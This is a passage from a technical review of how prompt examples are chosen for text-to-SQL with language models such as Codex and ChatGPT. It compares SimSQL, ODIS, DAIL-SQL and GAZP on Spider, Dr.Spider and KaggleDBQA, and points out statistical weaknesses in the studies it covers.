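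These margins cover only the choice of test questions. Another random draw of 50 examples could have scored noticeably higher or lower, and comparing the clustering method with a single draw doesn't show how often it would beat random selection. The best of the six alternatives probably also looks somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose it using the same test questions. Averaging over many random draws and then testing the best method on new questions would address both problems.

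TF-IDF clustering also did best on Scholar, a second test of the method, but the number of test questions is unclear. Most of the Scholar scores with three and five examples match whole numbers of correct answers out of 182, the size of the GeoQuery test set, while those with ten examples match whole numbers out of 315. The researchers may have used different questions or divided by the wrong total, so comparisons between five and ten examples on Scholar are unreliable.

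Zhuo and colleagues presented the study at a computational linguistics conference in May 2023. In the abstract, they make the same general claim, that well-chosen examples can improve robustness without much labelled data, but they give no figures that would show which baseline is right. Codex has been withdrawn, so nobody can rerun the experiment to find out. The researchers could still recalculate the scores if they kept the model's answers.

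### Is varied wording the cause?

Zhuo and colleagues link the results to lexical diversity, the variety of words in the chosen examples. Methods that chose examples with more varied wording tended to make Codex more robust.

A simple measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "Which states border Iowa" and "which states border Texas" have eight words in total, five of them different, for a ratio of 0.625. Replacing the second question with "how long is the Ohio river" raises the ratio to 1. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers the ratio, so a method that picks short questions can look more diverse than it is. Other measures correct for length, for example by counting the average number of words it takes for the ratio to drop below a fixed level.

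TF-IDF clustering would probably select examples with varied wording, since it separates questions that use different words. It might put "Which city has the most people?" and "What is the largest city?" in different groups and include both, whereas clustering on sentence embeddings would tend to keep only one. Having both in the prompt could help Codex with a paraphrased question about cities.

The evidence that varied wording is responsible comes from a correlation across only seven methods, including random choice. With seven points, even a correlation of 0.7 could plausibly arise by chance, since the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 0.75. That threshold assumes a single comparison, and using two datasets and several measures of diversity makes a chance correlation more likely.

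Varied wording also tends to come with varied SQL. Questions about borders, rivers, population density and mountains will use more tables and columns than questions mostly about borders. The benefit could come from the varied SQL rather than the wording. The experiment with altered examples suggests this, because paraphrases and replaced words add vocabulary without changing the SQL, and they helped less than ordinary examples. But the test is imperfect, since typos and deleted words are a poor substitute for the different ways people phrase a question.

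Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing prompts that contain the same SQL queries but differ in how varied the wording of their questions is. They could then keep the variety of wording constant and change how many tables and kinds of query the examples cover.

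## Prompt examples taken from other databases

Zhuo and colleagues took all their prompt examples from the database they were testing. A company that connects a text-to-SQL system to a new database usually has no such examples, because someone who knows SQL has to write the queries. The company can instead borrow question-and-SQL pairs from a public dataset such as Spider, or have a language model generate pairs for its own database.

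### ChatGPT with examples from Spider

Gu and colleagues tried borrowed examples with ChatGPT, as a comparison for ZeroNL2SQL. They added 10 or 20 pairs from Spider's training set to the prompt, either at random or because the questions resembled the test question. These are the execution accuracies on three Dr.Spider sets and KaggleDBQA:

| Test set | No examples | 10 random | 20 random | 10 similar | 20 similar |
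|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content equivalence | 54.5 | 51.3 | 54.2 | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| Value implies the column | 64.5 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 66.1 |
| Different stored text | 72.3 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| KaggleDBQA | 24.3 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 27.6 | 28.1 |
| Average | 53.9 | 54.5 | 56.7 | 54.7 | 56.3 |

The paper gives 51.6 as the average without examples, but the four scores above it average 53.9. Ten random examples therefore raised the average by 0.6 points rather than 2.9, and 20 raised it by 2.8 rather than 5.1.

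On KaggleDBQA, 20 random examples raised the number of correct answers from 45 to 55 out of 185, and 20 similar ones raised it to 52. On content equivalence, ChatGPT answered one or two fewer questions correctly out of 208 with 20 examples, and 12 fewer with ten. This is not surprising, since Spider's examples come from unaltered databases. An example with `WHERE pettype = 'dog'` doesn't show that another database now has a column called `is_dog`.

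Choosing examples with similar questions made no consistent difference. With 20 examples, it was slightly better than random choice on one set and slightly worse on the other three.

In a later experiment, the same researchers built the example pool from the test questions. The pool started empty, and each time ChatGPT answered a question correctly, they added the question and its SQL for use with later questions. Accuracy rose to 34.6% on KaggleDBQA and 64.9% on Dr.Spider's content equivalence set, a much larger gain than with Spider's examples. This method needs the gold SQL to check answers, so it wouldn't work for a database without labels. Dr.Spider also repeats many questions in several versions, so some examples may have included SQL very close to the correct answer.

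### Examples from the same database and from another one

Chang and Fosler-Lussier compared the two sources directly on Spider's development set. For examples from the same database, they drew at random from its other questions, leaving out any whose SQL had the same template as the test question's. For examples from elsewhere, they put a database from the training set at the start of the prompt, followed by some of its questions and queries. The figures are for Codex, with three distinct values from each column in the prompt:

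| Number of examples | Same database | One other database |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| 16 | 82.5 | 76.5 |

Sixteen examples raised the score by 6.8 points when they came from the same database and by 0.8 when they came from another. A single example slightly lowered the score in both cases.

Taking examples from several databases helped more than taking them from one, but adding too many lowered accuracy. The drop seemed to depend on the length of the prompt, starting at about 5,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Codex and 11,000 for a version of ChatGPT with a longer input limit, which is about 70% of each model's maximum. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so these thresholds probably don't apply to them.

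Examples from the same database helped Codex far more on KaggleDBQA than on Spider. *Selective Demonstrations for Cross-domain Text-to-SQL*, a second paper by Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023), tested the model with up to 30 of these examples. Its score rose from 75.7% to 84.6% on Spider and from 26.8% to 71.7% on KaggleDBQA.

The 45-point gain may be more than a company could expect from its first 30 labelled questions. KaggleDBQA has about 34 questions per database, so a prompt with 30 examples includes nearly all the other questions about the same database. The examples also come from the same annotation project as the test question and probably share its conventions.

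The prompt that scored 26.8% without examples included KaggleDBQA's column descriptions. Gu and colleagues had left them out of ChatGPT's prompt and got 24.3%. With the descriptions and sample values, ChatGPT scored 25.7%. Column descriptions evidently didn't solve the problem, although the two tests used different numbers of questions.

### What a model can learn from an example

Some of what a model learns from a prompt example applies to any database, such as answering with a single SQL query in the right dialect and nothing else. The model can also learn a dataset's conventions, such as whether to return the column used for sorting. A model shown examples from Spider learns Spider's conventions, which may not suit another dataset.

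Examples from other databases are less useful for teaching a model what a particular schema means. In KaggleDBQA's pesticide database, for instance, `origin = 2` marks imported samples. A model could learn this code from a question about imported samples paired with a query that uses it, but not from examples about concerts or pets.

To find out what made examples from the same database so useful, Chang and Fosler-Lussier altered them in several ways:

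- They shuffled the pairs, so that each question stood beside another question's SQL. Accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests that Codex used the link between a question and its query.
- They kept the questions but replaced the gold SQL with what Codex had written without examples. This helped a little on Spider and not at all on KaggleDBQA.
- They kept the gold SQL but had Codex write new questions for it. This helped a great deal on both datasets, and the benefit grew as they added examples.

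They conclude that the SQL in the examples matters more than the questions. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the second and third tests also differ in how many of the pairs were correct. Codex answers only about 27% of KaggleDBQA's questions correctly without examples, so most of the SQL it supplied there was probably wrong. The questions it wrote from gold SQL were probably much more accurate.

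The third test shows that examples can work well without a human's wording. This favours varied SQL over varied wording as the explanation for Zhuo and colleagues' results, although Chang and Fosler-Lussier ran the test only on unaltered questions.

### Choosing examples by their SQL

If the SQL matters most, it makes sense to choose examples whose queries resemble the one the test question needs. That query is unknown, so the model can write a first attempt without examples and use it to find examples with similar queries. Chang and Fosler-Lussier call their version SimSQL.

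SimSQL has Codex write SQL for the test question and for every question in the example pool. It then ranks the pool questions by how closely Codex's SQL for each one resembles its SQL for the test question. It compares SQL keywords and the names of tables and columns using BM25, a search-engine formula that, like TF-IDF, gives rare words more weight. SimSQL works down the ranking until it has five examples from each of four databases, and the prompt shows these examples with their gold SQL.

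For "How many female students come from France?", a search by question might return "Which students come from France?" A search by SQL would favour a query that counts rows and has two conditions, even if it is about cars. These are the scores for Codex with different ways of choosing borrowed examples:

| Choice of examples from other databases | Spider | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.7 | 38.0 |
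| Similar question | 81.2 | 42.6 |
| Similar SQL, using Codex's first attempt | 82.1 | 53.3 |
| Similar SQL, using the gold query | 82.9 | 56.2 |

On Spider, searching for examples by SQL beat searching by question by 0.9 points, or about nine questions, which could be chance. On KaggleDBQA, the lead was 10.7 points, or 29 of 272 questions. The last row is a best case because it uses the gold query, which nobody has in practice.

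The gain on KaggleDBQA may be large because SimSQL finds questions on which Codex made a similar first attempt. If that attempt was wrong, the gold SQL in the prompt shows the correction. For instance, if Codex tends to return an extra column with a certain kind of query, the prompt would include such queries without the extra column. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

Random examples also helped more in Chang and Fosler-Lussier's test than in the one by Gu and colleagues, by 11.2 points on KaggleDBQA compared with 5.4. The two tests used different models and different prompts. Gu and colleagues describe their examples as pairs of questions and SQL, while Chang and Fosler-Lussier also included the schema and some values for each borrowed database. A model can learn more from a query when the prompt also describes the tables the query refers to.

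*Enhancing Few-shot Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Nan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) selects prompt examples for both similarity and diversity. The method divides Spider's training pairs by the difficulty of their SQL. Within each level, it describes every query by the SQL elements it contains, groups similar queries, and takes the most central one from each group. A first attempt at the test question determines which level's examples go into the prompt.

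This method matches examples to questions quite loosely. Spider has four difficulty levels, so there are only four sets of examples, and a hard question about pets gets the same set as a hard question about concerts. Even so, Nan, Zhao and colleagues found that combining the two aims gave better results on average than the other ways of choosing. Spider is the only test set on which they could compare it with choosing similar questions, because OpenAI withdrew Codex before they had run that method on the others.

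Their best system scored 84.4% on Spider, 5.1 points above PICARD. It also used a summary of how the tables link and took a vote among answers from prompts with different numbers of examples, so we can't tell from the score how much the choice of examples contributed.

DAIL-SQL, from *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models* (Gao and colleagues, 2023), compares both questions and queries. Before comparing questions, it masks words specific to a subject. "How many female students come from France?" might become "How many [mask] come from [mask]?" The masked question would then match a question about singers from Spain as well as one about students. Without masking, a search by question can find an example on the same subject that needs quite different SQL.

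DAIL-SQL reached 86.2% on Spider's leaderboard. That score is for the complete system, including its own way of presenting the database and arranging the examples.

### Making examples for the new database

Even a well-chosen example from another database can't show how the new one stores its data. *Grounded Adaptation for Zero-shot Executable Semantic Parsing* describes GAZP, a method that generates labelled pairs for the new database without human help. Zhong and colleagues designed it in 2020 to retrain a model, but later researchers put such pairs in the prompt.

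GAZP starts from the queries in the training set and removes their column names and values, which leaves templates. It picks a template that the new database can fill and inserts random columns and values. For the student table from the first section, the result might be:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM student
WHERE sex = 'F' AND country = 'Germany';
```

This query returns 1. One model writes a question for it, and the text-to-SQL model translates that question back into SQL. GAZP keeps the question and query only if both queries return the same result. If the first model wrote "How many students come from Germany?", the second query would return 2, and GAZP would discard them.

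The check would miss the same mistake for France because both students from France are women, and GAZP would then keep a question that leaves out half of the query.

Zhong and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs for Spider's development databases, and 40,557 passed the check. Retraining on these and the original data raised execution accuracy from 55.4% to 59.2%. Without the check, accuracy fell to 52.3%, so the faulty pairs did more harm than the good ones helped. Generating pairs for the training databases instead gave 52.1%, so the benefit came from pairs about the new databases rather than from extra data in general.

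The researchers also checked 60 of the generated pairs by hand and found 51 correct. In one faulty pair, the question was which teacher had the most courses, but the SQL added up grades.

The templates are another limit. About 85% of the questions in Spider's development set use a template that also occurs in its training set. Spider's templates would cover a smaller share of the questions at a company whose users ask for unusual calculations.

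Chang and Fosler-Lussier combined generated and borrowed examples in ODIS. To generate examples, they used SHiP, a newer method that also fills templates but chooses columns more likely to occur together in a real query. Codex wrote the questions and translated them back into SQL as a check. This left 1,416 pairs for Spider's 20 databases and 512 for KaggleDBQA's eight.

ODIS chooses five of these generated examples that together cover the parts of Codex's first attempt, so no single query has to match the whole question. For the question about French women, it might pick one query that counts students by `sex` and another that filters on `country`. ODIS then adds 20 examples that SimSQL selects from four other databases. Chang and Fosler-Lussier set these numbers using Spider's training databases, not the test questions.

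| Model and dataset | No examples | Other databases | Generated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Spider | 75.7 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 85.2 |
| ChatGPT, Spider | 75.7 | 80.7 | 78.5 | 81.5 |
| Code Llama, Spider | 70.7 | 75.6 | 78.3 | 80.0 |
| Codex, KaggleDBQA | 26.8 | 53.3 | 45.2 | 54.8 |
| ChatGPT, KaggleDBQA | 25.7 | 45.6 | 33.1 | 52.9 |
| Code Llama, KaggleDBQA | 18.8 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 42.3 |

Prompts with both kinds of examples did best in every row, but by varying margins. On KaggleDBQA, the lead was about 20 questions for ChatGPT and only four for Codex. The combined prompt also had more examples than either alternative, which may explain part of its lead.

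The quality of the generated queries mattered a lot. When the researchers replaced SHiP with GAZP's way of filling templates, Codex with generated examples alone fell two points to 79.5% on Spider and more than 11 points to 33.8% on KaggleDBQA. Examples that people had written for the same databases did better than either method's, with 82.4% and 52.9%, almost exactly what Codex scored with the 20 borrowed examples.

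GAZP and SHiP take values from the database, so their generated examples can show how a column stores its values. If the column contains "FR", an example may include `country = 'FR'`. But the model that writes the question may be given only the code, and write "How many students come from FR?" The example would show the format without connecting it to the word "France". A code such as 2 for "imported" would be even harder to connect to its meaning this way.

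### Reworded questions, changed databases and newer models

Most of these scores are standard accuracy, so they don't show whether better examples make a model less sensitive to changes. Chang and Fosler-Lussier also ran Codex on Dr.Spider's nine sets of reworded questions:

| Examples in the prompt | Spider, unchanged | Dr.Spider, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 65.3 |
| Other databases | 82.1 | 70.9 |
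| Generated | 81.5 | 70.9 |
| Both | 85.2 | 73.4 |

With the examples, Codex scored well above PICARD's 65.0% on reworded questions. The examples raised Codex's accuracy by 8.1 points on these questions and 9.5 points on unchanged ones, so the gap between the two grew slightly, from 10.4 points to 11.8. This comparison is rough because the reworded sets contain a different mix of questions from the development set, and the paper gives no scores for the original versions of the reworded questions. Still, the examples seem to have helped about equally with both kinds of question, with no sign that they made Codex less sensitive to rewording.

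Nan, Zhao and colleagues tested on three variants of Spider with changed questions, including Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic. Combining similarity and diversity when choosing prompt examples again did better on average, but they report only execution accuracy, not the share of correct answers that stayed correct after the questions changed.

There is less evidence on changed databases. Chang and Fosler-Lussier didn't run ODIS on Dr.Spider's three database sets. The small loss that Gu and colleagues found on content equivalence comes from one model, with examples chosen at random or by question. Choosing examples by SQL might have worked better, and so might generating them from the altered database, since they would then use its new columns. Dr.Spider contains both versions of every item, so researchers could measure this directly.

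All these comparisons of ways to choose examples used models from 2023 or earlier. A stronger model may gain less from examples that show the form of SQL, but its training data still won't include a company's private codes or conventions. Kohita's tests used models from 2024 and 2025, but they compared prompts with and without examples, not different ways of choosing them. Five examples helped a lot on artificial data but little on real data with split tables.

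Developers still use example selection. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a system for financial data and compares it with an adapted version of DAIL-SQL, which retrieves similar queries from a stored collection. The developers had to add a separate step for identifying companies, because the database lists 20 million of them and no choice of examples could match a name in a question to the right entry. The adapted version also had no second attempts, checks on query structure or rules for matters such as currency conversion, so comparing it with the full system can't isolate the effect of choosing examples.
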